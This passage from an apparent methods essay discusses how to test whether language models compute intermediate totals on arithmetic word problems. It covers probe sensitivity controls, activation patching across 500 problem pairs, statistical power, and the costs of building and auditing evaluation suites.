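The probe on Qwen did worse without a planted signal than with even the weakest one, so any natural signal of the same form must be very faint. This control tests the probe's sensitivity to only one kind of signal, and the model could still encode its answer in a form the probe can't read. On a set of logic puzzles, the same probe couldn't find a planted signal at one tenth strength, so its failure to find a natural signal there is much weaker evidence against one.

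The redesigned study could plant the intermediate total at several strengths and report the weakest one the probe detects. It should also run the probe on artificial states that contain only copies and mixtures of the operands, where the probe should detect no computed total. These tests would show whether the probe misses real totals or reports false ones.

Patching states between 500 pairs of problems could test whether the model uses the total. As in the relay tests, the pairs would be chosen so that the patch should produce a distinctive wrong answer if it does. The patch also needs to be checked at a place where it should work. Han and colleagues first tested their steering method just before the model gave its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the signal.

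With 500 pairs, the standard error would be 0.6 points if the true success rate were 2% and 1.3 points if it were 10%, so the two rates would be easy to distinguish. Smaller sets are much less useful. Han and colleagues required at least 150 items to reach a verdict, and one of their sets had only 61.

### The cost

Few teams can afford the task suites and controls that wider claims need. SOOHAK's organisers set aside $260,000 to pay contributors, at $36 to $3,623 per accepted question, and the whole project had about $550,000 in government funding. If every new method needed a suite like that, small research groups would publish very little.

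School-level problems are much cheaper. At SOOHAK's lowest rate of $36 per problem, the 500 new word problems would cost $18,000. Counting each old problem once, two people would each audit about 1,400 items, which would take around 230 hours in total at five minutes per item. Many teams could share the expense and the work, because the same suite can test any number of methods. To keep the suite useful, its owners could publish the generators but keep the written problems private and replace them from time to time.

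Running the models needn't be expensive either. If four versions of each of three models answer all 4,200 items once, they produce about 50,000 answers, most of them short. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on competition mathematics, with 28 combinations of model and training method and 32 answers per problem. Its percentages imply about 300 problems, or roughly 266,000 answers. The 32 answers per problem make the scores on those problems precise, but more problems would have given better evidence about mathematics in general. The paper also tests logical and algorithmic tasks, so testing outside mathematics is clearly feasible for a paper about a new method.

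Targeted testing can save more when failures are very rare. Kim and colleagues concentrate on inputs likely to cause failures, and report needing up to 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling. This applies mainly to capable models on problems they almost always solve. Random sampling already finds many failures in a small model that gets 16% on GSM8K.

The objection is stronger for large models, where training four matched versions could cost far more than writing and auditing the problems. A team could then train the matched versions at a smaller size and say that the comparison might not hold for the larger model. A team that can't afford that can still publish its scores on GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith, but it would have to claim only that the method helps a particular model with short English word problems, and leave "reasoning" out of the title.
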